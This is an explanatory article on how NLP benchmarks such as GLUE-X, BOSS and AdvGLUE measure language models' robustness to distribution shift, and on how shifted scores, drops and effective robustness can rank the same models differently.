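# Multi-task benchmarks of robustness to distribution shift in language, and what their aggregate scores can show

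## Distribution shift, GLUE and the single benchmark score

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. Most published test scores come from data much like the training data, so they can overstate how well a model will handle other kinds of text. To measure robustness to shift in language, researchers have built benchmarks that test one model on many tasks, using test sets from unfamiliar sources for each task, and average the results into one score. These benchmarks follow the form of GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks published in 2018, whose single score was for some years a common way to compare language models. GLUE's own average does not measure robustness to shift, but it is easy to confuse with the later scores because the benchmarks look so similar.

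### Kinds of shift

Suppose developers train a sentiment classifier, a program that labels reviews positive or negative, on a collection of film reviews. They hold some of the reviews out of training, then check how many of those the classifier labels correctly. Performance on test data from the same source as the training data is the in-distribution (ID) score. Without training the classifier further, the developers then test it on reviews of phones and kitchen appliances. These product reviews are a shifted test set, which has the same task but comes from another source or has been altered on purpose. Researchers often call such data out-of-distribution (OOD).

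A sentiment classifier trained only on film reviews may make errors on phone reviews because the same word can express different sentiments in each. "Unpredictable" is usually praise when it describes a plot, but a complaint when it describes a phone's battery. Human readers understand both uses, but a classifier that has learned to associate the word with a positive label may well misclassify the complaint.

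*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), defines test data as in-distribution (ID) if P(X, Y), the probability of text X occurring with label Y, is the same in training and testing, and as out-of-distribution if it differs. Since P(X, Y) is the product of P(X) and P(Y|X), the change can be in which texts occur, in which label a given text receives, or in both. The phone battery example belongs to the first case, called covariate shift, because sentences about batteries hardly occur in film reviews, but the correct label for the whole sentence would be the same anywhere. An ID score is useful because the average error on a large enough sample from a distribution is close to the expected error on that distribution, but it need not be close to the expected error on a different one.

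Researchers also classify shifts by their cause. The data can come from a new domain, a source with no examples in the training data, as product reviews do for the film classifier. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, treats this case as "domain generalization". Group proportions can change while the groups stay the same, as when horror films make up a tenth of the training reviews and half of the test reviews; *WILDS* calls this "subpopulation shift". The relation between text and label can change, as when the film site counts a lukewarm three-star review as positive and the shop counts the same words as negative. Someone can also deliberately alter the text, for example by adding typing errors or substituting synonyms, to test whether the classifier's answer changes even though the meaning has not. A single shifted test set often combines several of these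 changes.

### Nine tasks and one average

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the General Language Understanding Evaluation (*GLUE*) from existing datasets. Each of its nine tasks requires a judgement about one English sentence or a pair of sentences.

| Task | What the model judges | Source of the text | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | Books and articles on linguistics | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
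| SST-2 | Whether a sentence is positive or negative | Film reviews | 67,000 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | Online news | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | Headlines, captions, inference data | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | Quora, a question-and-answer site | 364,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
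| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | Ten genres of speech and writing | 393,000 | Accuracy on "matched" and "mismatched" genres |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Wikipedia | 105,000 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows once a noun replaces its pronoun | Fiction books (test set) | 634 | Accuracy |

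Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. It is useful when one label is much more common than the other, as is Matthews correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. For STS-B, the two correlations compare the model's similarity ratings with those of human annotators.

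The GLUE score is a plain average over the nine tasks. If a task has two metrics, they are averaged first. The best baseline in the original paper scored 33.6 on CoLA, 90.4 on SST-2, 81.2 on MRPC (the mean of 78.0 and 84.4), 73.7 on QQP, 73.3 on STS-B, 74.3 on MNLI, 79.8 on QNLI, 58.9 on RTE and 65.1 on WNLI, all scaled to 100. The mean is 70.0. The WNLI score reflects no skill, because Wang and colleagues gave every baseline the score from always guessing the more common label, which none of them could beat.

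GLUE covers many tasks because it was designed to favour models that carry knowledge from one task to another. The paper opens by remarking that human understanding of language is general, flexible and robust, while most models at the time suited one task and struggled with out-of-domain data. GLUE allows a separate model for each task, but it includes several tasks with little training data. A model with only 634 or 2,500 examples to learn from was expected to fall behind one that could also learn from the other tasks. Early results mildly supported this expectation, with the best jointly trained model averaging 70.0 and the best set of separately trained models averaging 66.5.

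GLUE also has a diagnostic set, which does not count towards the average score. Wang and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited them by hand into pairs that test particular features of language, such as double negation or the scope of "all". This produced 1,100 labelled examples, which submitted systems classify using their MNLI classifier. On a three-class version of the Matthews correlation, six language-processing researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of the examples, while the best baseline scored 0.28. The baseline did poorly on this unfamiliar material, but Wang and colleagues intended the set for analysing errors and comparing models, and warned against using the hand-picked examples to judge performance in applications.

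### Past the human baselines

Models passed the estimated human score on GLUE about fifteen months after the benchmark appeared. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance by hiring crowdworkers, giving them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and taking the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. The workers averaged 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 as of May 24, 2019, and by early July another had reached 88.4.

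Passing the human estimate meant less than it sounds. Nangia and Bowman called the estimate conservative, and on CoLA linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 4.9 points higher than the crowdworkers. The most telling result is for QQP, the Quora task, where the workers reached an F1 of 59.5 and BERT, then one of the leading models, reached 72.1. The two researchers found it hard to write concise instructions that matched the dataset's labels, whereas BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs to learn from. When they cut BERT's training to 1,000 examples, its F1 fell to 55.8, below the human figure. So some of BERT's lead came from familiarity with one dataset's conventions, and there is no reason to expect that to help on question pairs that other people collected and labelled.

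The GLUE team responded with a harder benchmark, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). It has eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE, and adds question answering and longer passages. The team rejected proposed tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. They kept GLUE's average score and weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. Objections to such averages came later. They estimated human performance at 89.8, while their best baseline scored 71.5.

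That gap closed in under two years. Microsoft's paper *DeBERTa* reports scores of 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for an ensemble of several models on the leaderboard of January 6, 2021. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* names Google's T5 + Meena as the other system that had passed the human score by then. The human baseline was again open to dispute, because four of its eight scores came from earlier papers and not from the SuperGLUE team's own annotators. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such baselines are too unreliable to support claims of superhuman performance.

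*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general-purpose benchmarks, describes how the field came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as a general marker of progress. Neither can now separate strong models. Codesota's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page from an independent results tracker, lists both as saturated, with the top aggregate score stuck at about 91 and no submissions of frontier models since 2022. The tracker is a secondary source, but its account fits the history of the leaderboards. GLUE's datasets have since been reused as the training data in robustness tests.

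### Breadth of tasks and breadth of shifts

A high GLUE score shows that a model, or a family of models built on one pretrained base, can learn many different tasks when given labelled examples of each. For most of these tasks, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. SST-2, the film-review task described above, uses film reviews for both, so BERT's 94.9 on it is an ID score. Since most of the scores in the GLUE average are ID scores, the average is roughly an ID score too. It covers many tasks, but a developer who wants to use the classifier on product reviews without labelling any learns very little from it.

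The clearest exception within GLUE is the mismatched part of MNLI. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) drew sentences from ten genres but put only five of them (fiction, government documents, *Slate* articles, telephone calls and travel guides) in the training data. The matched test set covers those five genres, and the mismatched set covers the rest, including face-to-face conversation, fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission's report. GLUE reports the two accuracies separately before averaging them.

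Part of CoLA's test set is also shifted. Alex Warstadt, Amanpreet Singh and Samuel Bowman report in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) that 533 of the 1,063 test sentences come from six sources absent from the training data. GLUE combines these with the other sentences in a single score. In QQP and WNLI, the proportions of labels shift between training and testing, and GLUE has no separate score for this shift either.

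The average is still not a robustness score, because mismatched accuracy counts for half of one task in nine, or one eighteenth of the total. A model that lost 18 points of accuracy on the unseen genres and nothing elsewhere would see its GLUE score fall by one point.

Models scored almost as well on those genres. ESIM, one of the strongest inference models of 2017, scored 72.3 on the matched set and 72.1 on the mismatched one. Williams and colleagues expected the gap to become more obvious once models could fit the training genres better. Two years later, BERT scored much higher on both sets, but the gap was still only 0.8 points (86.7 and 85.9). Taken alone, these scores suggest that changing the source of the text hardly affects performance.

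In the same 2017 experiments, the mismatched score was a very poor guide to how the MNLI-trained ESIM would do on SNLI, an older dataset for the same task with sentences from image captions. The model's score fell by only 0.2 points on five unseen genres but by more than 11 on SNLI, to 60.7. ESIM could handle the captions, since it reached 86.7 on them after training on SNLI's own data. Part of the reason for the small drop on the unseen genres is probably that they closely resembled some of the seen ones. For example, a simple model trained only on telephone calls did slightly better on face-to-face conversation than on telephone calls. One pool of crowdworkers also wrote the second sentence of each pair for all ten genres, under similar instructions, so any habits of theirs would appear in both MNLI test sets.

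A robustness suite covers a range of distribution shifts as well as many tasks. For each task, it keeps the training data fixed and changes the test set, using several test sets where it can. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps GLUE's training sets and tests on data from other sources. For example, a classifier trained on SST-2's film reviews has to label Amazon and Yelp reviews without having seen any from either site. AdvGLUE, a related suite, uses examples made deliberately difficult for current models.

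## How suites of shifted language tasks are built

Researchers make shifted test sets either by taking examples from another source, which produces a natural shift, or by altering existing examples, which produces a synthetic one. Data from another source is real text, but different people labelled it under different instructions, so its labels may not mean quite the same thing. Altered examples keep their original labels, and someone has to check that each label is still correct.

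### Test data from other sources

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) built an early suite of realistic shifts from seven datasets. They used it to compare models such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of general text before training on any task, with older designs that lack this pretraining. Scores fell on the shifted data for both groups, but much less for the pretrained models. Larger pretrained models were not always more robust, and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) could reduce robustness. More varied pretraining data seemed to help.

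GLUE-X, which appeared in 2022 and then in the *Findings* of ACL 2023, applies the same idea to most of GLUE. For each of eight tasks, Yang and colleagues train a model on the GLUE data under several training settings, keep the version that scores best on GLUE's validation data, and test it on the shifted data. They leave out WNLI because it has too little data, and they average the results by task, as GLUE does.

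A shifted test set has to use the same types of label as its GLUE task. Many existing datasets already did, but some needed conversion. Yang and colleagues rounded the fractional similarity ratings in SICK, a collection of sentence pairs, to five whole-number classes. They also rewrote NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, in the format of QNLI.

The new test set for CoLA contains 304,277 items built from English exams for high-school students. Each item is an exam question with its gap filled in, labeled acceptable if the answer is correct and unacceptable if it is wrong. One unacceptable item is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." The mistake is in how the reply fits the question, whereas CoLA's examples are single sentences from the linguistics literature. The exam items therefore change the kind of text and arguably also what counts as a mistake.

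The table lists the test sets for each task, with the scores of ELECTRA-large, a pretrained model from 2020 that had the highest average on both GLUE and the shifted data.

| GLUE task | Shifted test sets | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, shifted | Humans, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews | 97.25 | 94.67 | 92.36 |
| MNLI | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 89.29 | 76.94 | 84.13 |
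| QNLI | NewsQA | 93.65 | 80.44 | 81.10 |
| RTE | SciTail, HANS | 88.45 | 78.74 | 83.47 (provisional) |
| MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 92.60 | 69.96 | 84.70 (provisional) |
| QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 89.84 | 77.24 | 85.43 (provisional) |
| STS-B | SICK | 88.06 | 81.14 | 80.28 |
| CoLA | Grammar Test (exam items) | 74.33 | 37.85 | 58.98 |
| Average | | 89.18 | 74.62 | 81.31 |

The paper reports 13 shifted datasets but lists 14. Some are used for more than one task, which makes 16 pairings of task and test set. Not all the shifts are natural, since HANS consists of sentences generated from templates to catch models that judge entailment by counting shared words.

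Every model did worse on the shifted data. The mean relative drop across the 19 models in the main comparison was 20.05%. ELECTRA-large fell by 14.56 points overall, or 16.33% of its in-distribution score. The size of the drop varied a great deal by task. ELECTRA-large lost under 3 points on reviews and over 36 on the exam items.

Yang and colleagues also tested people. Annotators read short instructions and a few examples from the original GLUE data, then labelled 1,000 items from each shifted set. They averaged 81.31 on the shifted sets, compared with 87.10 on GLUE, a relative drop of 6.65%. They beat every model on five of the eight tasks: MNLI, RTE, MRPC, QQP and CoLA. However, according to a footnote in the paper, the human figures for RTE, MRPC and QQP were still being adjusted, so only the leads on MNLI and CoLA are based on settled figures.

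The drop in human scores may also be only a rough measure of how much the shift affects people. The figure of 87.10 matches the average that Nangia and Bowman reported in 2019 for all nine GLUE tasks. If Yang and colleagues took it from there, the two human scores come from different workers and slightly different sets of tasks.

### Choosing the harder datasets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, criticised GLUE-X for choosing datasets mainly by popularity. For example, SST-2 and IMDb both contain film reviews, so a model trained on one and tested on the other faces little shift. Their suite, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted test sets. The tasks are sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, entailment, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and extractive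 question answering (marking the words in a passage that answer a question).

BOSS has explicit rules for selecting datasets. The training dataset should be large and varied. Each shifted dataset should come from a different source and differ in meaning from the training data. Among the remaining candidates, Yuan and colleagues prefer those on which a model fitted to the training data does worst.

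For sentiment, they started with seven datasets and chose Amazon reviews for training because these cover 29 product categories. They measured similarity between datasets with SimCSE, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They averaged these lists over each dataset and compared the averages, with a score of 100 meaning that two averages point in the same direction. They trained T5-large, a pretrained model, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on all seven datasets.

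T5-large scored 90.94 on Amazon's own test set, 95.63 on DSC (another collection of Amazon reviews), 92.69 on IMdb and 89.25 on Yelp. It scored lower on the three datasets that BOSS uses, with 75.16 on the film reviews in SST, 49.90 on the tweets in SemEval and 47.38 on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a sentiment model. BOSS uses SST rather than IMDb for film reviews because T5-large did worse on SST and because SST was slightly less similar to the Amazon reviews.

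In practice, difficulty seems to have mattered more than dissimilarity. DynaSent has a similarity of 57.30 to the Amazon reviews, higher than Yelp's 49.22 or IMDb's 36.67, but it caused the largest drop. For toxicity and question answering, Yuan and colleagues kept two sets with similarities of about 95 and 96 to the training data. They considered this reasonable because both sets were made by altering or building on the training data to expose a model's weaknesses. They rejected two other toxicity datasets as too similar at 76 and 80.

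They also used BOSS to test five methods meant to make models more robust, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the task. The most effective was FreeLB, which trains a model on slightly altered versions of its input. It improved results on just over half the datasets.

### Altering existing examples

AdvGLUE keeps the GLUE training data and changes the test sentences. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks: SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI. Most are programs that search for a small change that makes a particular model answer wrongly. Some find the words that most affect the model's answer and replace them with typos or synonyms. Others rephrase the sentence or add a distraction, such as a random web link at the end of a question.

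The automatic attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa (a model with BERT's design and longer pretraining) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Wang, Xu and colleagues kept an altered example only if it fooled all three. They then discarded word-level changes that affected more than 15% of the words, and kept the rephrased sentences closest in meaning to the originals. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them chose its original label.

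About nine in ten altered examples failed at some stage of the checks. The paper's abstract attributes this to changed meanings and confused annotators, but in its detailed breakdown most of the losses come from the automatic filters, which removed 60 to 80% of the examples before any person saw them. The human check still mattered a great deal, because many of the remaining examples had labels that people could not agree on or that no longer fitted the text. Counting these as model errors would have made the models look less robust than they were. The automatic filters selected for difficulty, because an example had to fool three models to pass.

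The final test set has 4,978 examples, including some that people had written for earlier adversarial datasets. Wang, Xu and colleagues took a similar number of examples from each type of attack so that no single type would dominate.

ELECTRA-large fell from 93.16 on GLUE to 41.69 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa-large did best, falling from 92.67 to 60.86. BERT-large got 33.03% of the sentiment examples right, when guessing between the two labels would get about half. A model can only do that badly if the examples mislead it, and they were selected for misleading models. The paper therefore describes AdvGLUE as an "approximately worst-case" scenario. The examples also worked on ELECTRA-large, which was not among the models under attack but still did worse than RoBERTa-large, which scored 50.21.

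### Several kinds of shift for one task

Ye, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*, combined natural and synthetic shifts in COLDQA. It has a single task, extractive question answering, and a single training dataset, SQuAD, with 87,599 questions about Wikipedia passages. The test sets cover three kinds of change:

- **Text corruption:** questions containing errors typical of speech recognisers, keyboards and translation software. One version has errors from human annotators and the other has computer-generated errors.
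- **Language change:** questions in languages other than English, from two datasets called XQuAD and MLQA.
- **Domain change:** English questions from five other datasets, including NewsQA and TriviaQA.

Ye and colleagues used XLM-R, a model pretrained on many languages, so that a model trained on English questions had some chance of answering questions in other languages. The larger version of XLM-R reached an F1 (here, the overlap in words between its answer and the correct one) of 79.91 and 78.37 on the two corrupted sets, 78.77 and 72.58 on the two multilingual sets, and 59.46 on average across the five domain sets. The COLDQA average of 73.82 is the mean of these five numbers, so corruption and language each make up two fifths of it, and domain change, the hardest for this model, makes up one fifth. Weighting the three kinds of change equally would lower the average to 71.4.

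COLDQA leaves out adversarial examples. It was built to test whether a model can improve after deployment by continuing to learn from the unlabelled questions it receives. Combining this continued learning with more robust initial training raised the average F1 from 73.82 to as much as 77.93.

### What selection does to the average

How far a model's score falls depends heavily on the choice of test sets. T5-large was trained on MNLI for both GLUE-X and BOSS, with nearly the same in-distribution score, but its score fell 12.5 points in GLUE-X (from 88.83 to 76.36) and 43.9 in BOSS (from 89.40 to an average of 45.5). GLUE-X tests it on SNLI, SICK and MNLI's mismatched genres. BOSS leaves out the mismatched genres as too similar to the training data, and its three test sets include contracts with premises nearly ninety times as long as MNLI's.

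Yuan and colleagues tested a trained model on all the candidates before choosing, so their results also show what would have happened without the selection. BOSS reports each test set separately, so the averages below are calculated from its scores. The model is T5, except for named entity recognition, where it is DeBERTa.

| Task and training data | Chosen test sets | ID score | Mean of the three chosen | Mean of all candidates |
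|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon) | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 90.94 | 57.48 | 75.00 (6 sets) |
| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 87.15 | 63.36 | 72.27 (7 sets) |
| Entailment (MNLI) | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 89.40 | 45.52 | 62.94 (7 sets) |
| Named entities (Few-NERD) | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 79.89 | 54.19 | 57.30 (4 sets) |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 93.14 | 50.81 | 64.75 (7 sets) |
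| Average | | 88.10 | 54.27 | 66.45 |

The average drop is 33.8 points on the chosen sets and 21.7 on all the candidates, so more than a third of the BOSS drop depends on which sets were chosen. Not all of this difference comes from the preference for hard datasets, because some of the rejected sets came from the same source as the training data, and a few had only two possible labels instead of three, which makes them easier.

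An average over such test sets measures how a model performs under conditions chosen because they cause trouble, and does not estimate typical performance in use. For example, when T5-large is trained on Amazon reviews, its accuracy falls by less than two points on Yelp reviews, from 90.94 to 89.25, but by an average of 33 points on the BOSS sentiment test sets.

A stress test is still worth building, because if every model does as well on a shifted set as on the original data, the set cannot show which model is more robust. An easy suite also becomes obsolete quickly, as GLUE did, and Yuan and colleagues wanted theirs to last. For someone comparing two training methods, a low average that leaves room for improvement is more useful than a realistic one near the maximum score.

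Estimating typical performance would require test sets that represent the situations where people use the model, weighted by how often each occurs. None of these suites has such a sample. The datasets in GLUE-X were chosen because researchers use them often, not because they are hard, but that doesn't make them representative of applications. So neither ELECTRA-large's 74.62 on GLUE-X nor its 41.69 on AdvGLUE is a forecast of how well it would perform in a particular application.

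Selecting test sets by low scores also makes it harder to tell whether the shift caused those scores. A model may do badly on a test set because the data is unfamiliar, or because the questions are hard for any model. Training the model on data from the new source can help separate the two, as Williams and colleagues did with ESIM and SNLI. BOSS contains a weaker version of this check for some larger models. ANLI is an entailment dataset that people wrote to make models fail. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 49.47 on it with examples from MNLI in the prompt, and 49.72 with examples from ANLI itself. A few examples in a prompt are no substitute for full training, but the result suggests that much of ANLI's difficulty has little to do with unfamiliarity.

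### Later models

These scores are out of date, since most of the models in GLUE-X and AdvGLUE date from 2018 to 2020 and the newest in BOSS from early 2023. Yang and colleagues added two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, which were given one example of each label in the prompt and had no training on the task. The score of text-davinci-003 fell from 76.49 to 64.98 and that of gpt-3.5-turbo from 78.39 to 66.90, both relative drops of about 15%. The paper reports these drops in points, as 11.51 and 11.49, but compares them directly with the human drop of 6.65%, which is relative. It also warns that the models' training data may have included the test data.

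In BOSS, the models trained on each task generally scored higher on in-distribution data, while the large language models did better on most of the shifted sets. On DynaSent, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.46 without any examples, 27 points above T5-large, but it was 5 points worse on the Amazon reviews. Some of the gain on DynaSent is surely general progress, but DynaSent was included partly because T5-large did so badly on it, and a test set chosen for one model's failures may not be as hard for a model trained differently.

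More recent evaluations of large language models have reused parts of these suites. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) uses AdvGLUE++, an expanded AdvGLUE, and two other datasets that it assumes are out-of-distribution for the models. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety and security tests, gives each model a single "OOD Robustness Score". One of its tests has 9,592 sentences made by rewriting SST-2's film reviews in other styles, either by paraphrasing or by replacing single words, such as "do" with "doth". *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still includes BOSS and DynaSent among its robustness benchmarks. All three papers were published before the leading models of 2026 came out.

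## Shifted score, drop and effective robustness

Researchers report robustness to shift in three main ways. The first is the shifted score itself. The second is the drop from the in-distribution (ID) score, in points or as a share of that score. The third, effective robustness, compares a model's shifted score with the score expected of other models with the same ID score. These measures can rank the same models differently.

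| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted score | shifted | How well does the model do on the shifted data? |
| Drop | ID − shifted | How many points does it lose? |
| Relative drop | (ID − shifted) / ID | What share of its ID score does it lose? |
| Effective robustness | shifted − β(ID) | Does it do better on the shifted data than its ID score predicts? |

β(ID) is a predicted shifted score, read off a line fitted to a set of reference models.

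Anyone choosing a model for the shifted data needs the shifted score. A shop that wants to label phone reviews should take the classifier that labels the most of them correctly, however well it did on film reviews. The drop is useful for deciding how far to discount an ID score. It is a poor guide to which model is better, because a program that guesses at random between two equally common labels scores about 50% on both test sets and so has almost no drop.

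Effective robustness is mainly useful to people who develop training methods, because a method that raises the shifted score may simply have made the model better at the task everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to separate this general improvement from a gain in robustness. They compare a model that scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones with a model that scores 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better on the shifted images, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. To judge whether 76% is a good result for a model with an ID score of 90%, we need to know how other models with that ID score do on the shifted images.

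### Fitting the baseline

To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 image classifiers trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with no special method for robustness. They measured each model's accuracy on the standard test set and on a shifted one, then fitted a straight line that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. A model on this line has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop.

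They rescaled both accuracies before fitting the line, using the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy as a fraction. The baseline is then

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where the regression supplies w and b, and expit, the inverse of logit, turns the result back into an accuracy.

One reason for rescaling is that a straight line through raw percentages can predict accuracies below 0 or above 100. Another is that gaining a point is usually harder near the top. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and on the logit scale it is as large a gain as going from 50% to about 68%. The rescaled points also lie closer to a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same with the probit function, which has a very similar shape.

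An invented example shows how the measures can give conflicting results. It uses raw percentages to keep the arithmetic simple, and its baseline is β(x) = 1.2x − 35.

| Model | ID score | Shifted score | Drop | Relative drop | β(ID) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | 15 | 16.7% | 73 | +2 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 16 | 20.0% | 61 | +3 |

Model A has the higher shifted score and the smaller drop, but B has the higher effective robustness. On this baseline, a typical model with an ID score of 90 loses 17 points, and one with a score of 80 loses 19. Effective robustness equals the expected drop minus the actual drop, so it is 2 points for A and 3 for B. A is still the better choice for use on the shifted data, where it scores 11 points more. B may interest researchers more, because they could try its training method on a stronger model.

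The simpler measures also assume a baseline. Comparing models by their drop in points assumes that all models normally lose the same number of points, and comparing them by relative drop assumes that they normally lose the same share. The reference models in the invented case fit neither assumption, because the better models lose fewer points and a smaller share. Comparing models by drop therefore credits A for something that most models with a high ID score would also achieve.

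Effective robustness can be misleading too, because a method can raise it while making the model worse. Taori and colleagues used neighbouring video frames to test classifiers trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to pixels. These classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50, a common design, scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted test than the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a useful method also raise the shifted score, a gain they call "relative robustness".

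### The GLUE-X models in a different order

The GLUE-X suite tests GLUE-trained models on data from other sources. Yang and colleagues rank its 19 models by both shifted average and relative drop. T5-small is 12th by shifted average but 5th by relative drop, while ELECTRA-base is 8th by shifted average but 15th by relative drop.

They do not report effective robustness, but their 19 pairs of averages are enough to estimate it. A straight line fitted to the pairs is roughly β(x) = 1.195x − 33.2, close to the invented baseline above. The table shows four of the models, with their ranks among all 19 in brackets.

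| Model | ID average | Shifted average | Drop in points | Relative drop | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 89.18 | 74.62 (1) | 14.56 (1) | 16.33% (1) | +1.22 (2) |
| T5-base | 85.92 | 70.05 (5) | 15.87 (4) | 18.47% (4) | +0.55 (5) |
| ELECTRA-base | 85.92 | 67.78 (8) | 18.14 (joint 17) | 21.11% (15) | −1.72 (19) |
| T5-small | 80.35 | 65.43 (12) | 14.92 (3) | 18.57% (5) | +2.59 (1) |

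T5-base and ELECTRA-base have the same ID average, so T5-base ranks higher on every measure. The measures can rank two models differently only when their ID scores differ, as with T5-small and ELECTRA-base. T5-small has the third-lowest ID average of the 19 models, and the two with lower averages both lost more than 18 points, so its loss of 14.92 is small by comparison. Even so, ELECTRA-base scores 2.35 points higher on the shifted data.

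The exact order in the last column is not very reliable. The line is fitted to only 19 models, including the ones it is used to judge, and 15 of them lie within one point of it. Training the same models again could easily reorder those 15. The two extremes are a little more reliable, since T5-small stays first and ELECTRA-base last when the line is fitted to logits instead. By comparison, the human annotators would be about 10 points above the line, although their ID and shifted averages may come from different groups of people.

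### How closely shifted scores follow ID scores

Effective robustness only makes sense if the ID score predicts the shifted score fairly well. Miller and colleagues tested this on images using more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each shift, they trained many models on the same data and compared their accuracies on the ID and shifted test sets.

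On several shifts the relation was almost exact. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, a line explained 99.7% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on a newer test set collected in a similar way. For satellite images from later years, a line explained 98.4%. On the newer CIFAR-10 test set, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line, so a higher shifted score obtained in any of these ways would have brought no effective robustness.

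Question answering shows a similar pattern. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other datasets. Models fully trained on SQuAD followed the same trend regardless of architecture. So did models trained with two methods designed to improve robustness, including FreeLB, the most effective method tested in BOSS.

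The result for architecture seems to conflict with GLUE-X, which concluded that the type of model matters more than its size. GLUE-X based this on relative drops, which for T5 range only from 16.98% to 18.57% across three sizes. All three T5 models are also above the line described earlier, but ELECTRA is above it at two sizes and ranks last of all the models at the third. The two studies also use different tasks, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the disagreement.

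Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model. Suppose that the examples with each of two labels form a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

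probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the random movement hardly affects its answers. The changes in distance and spread weaken every classifier in the same proportion, which puts them all on one line.

The argument fails if someone chooses the direction of the shift to defeat particular classifiers. This matters for suites such as AdvGLUE, where every automatically altered example had to fool three models. Taori and colleagues found a related effect with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among the better models. Taori and colleagues therefore had to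 fit separate lines on either side of ResNet-50. A single baseline would probably fit AdvGLUE poorly for the same reason.

### Exceptions to the line

The ID and shifted averages in GLUE-X have a correlation of about 0.96, but the relation can be much less regular on single tasks. On MRPC, the task of judging whether two news sentences mean the same, GLUE-X describes the two scores as inversely correlated in its main text and their linear correlation as extremely weak in its appendix. The scores in its tables give a positive correlation of about 0.6, so the relation is better described as loose than inverse. T5-small, for example, ranks 15th on MRPC but second on the shifted test sets. A line fitted to the scores for this task would therefore predict shifted scores poorly.

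Other exceptions are clearer. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The line also fit poorly when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, explaining only 44% of the variation.

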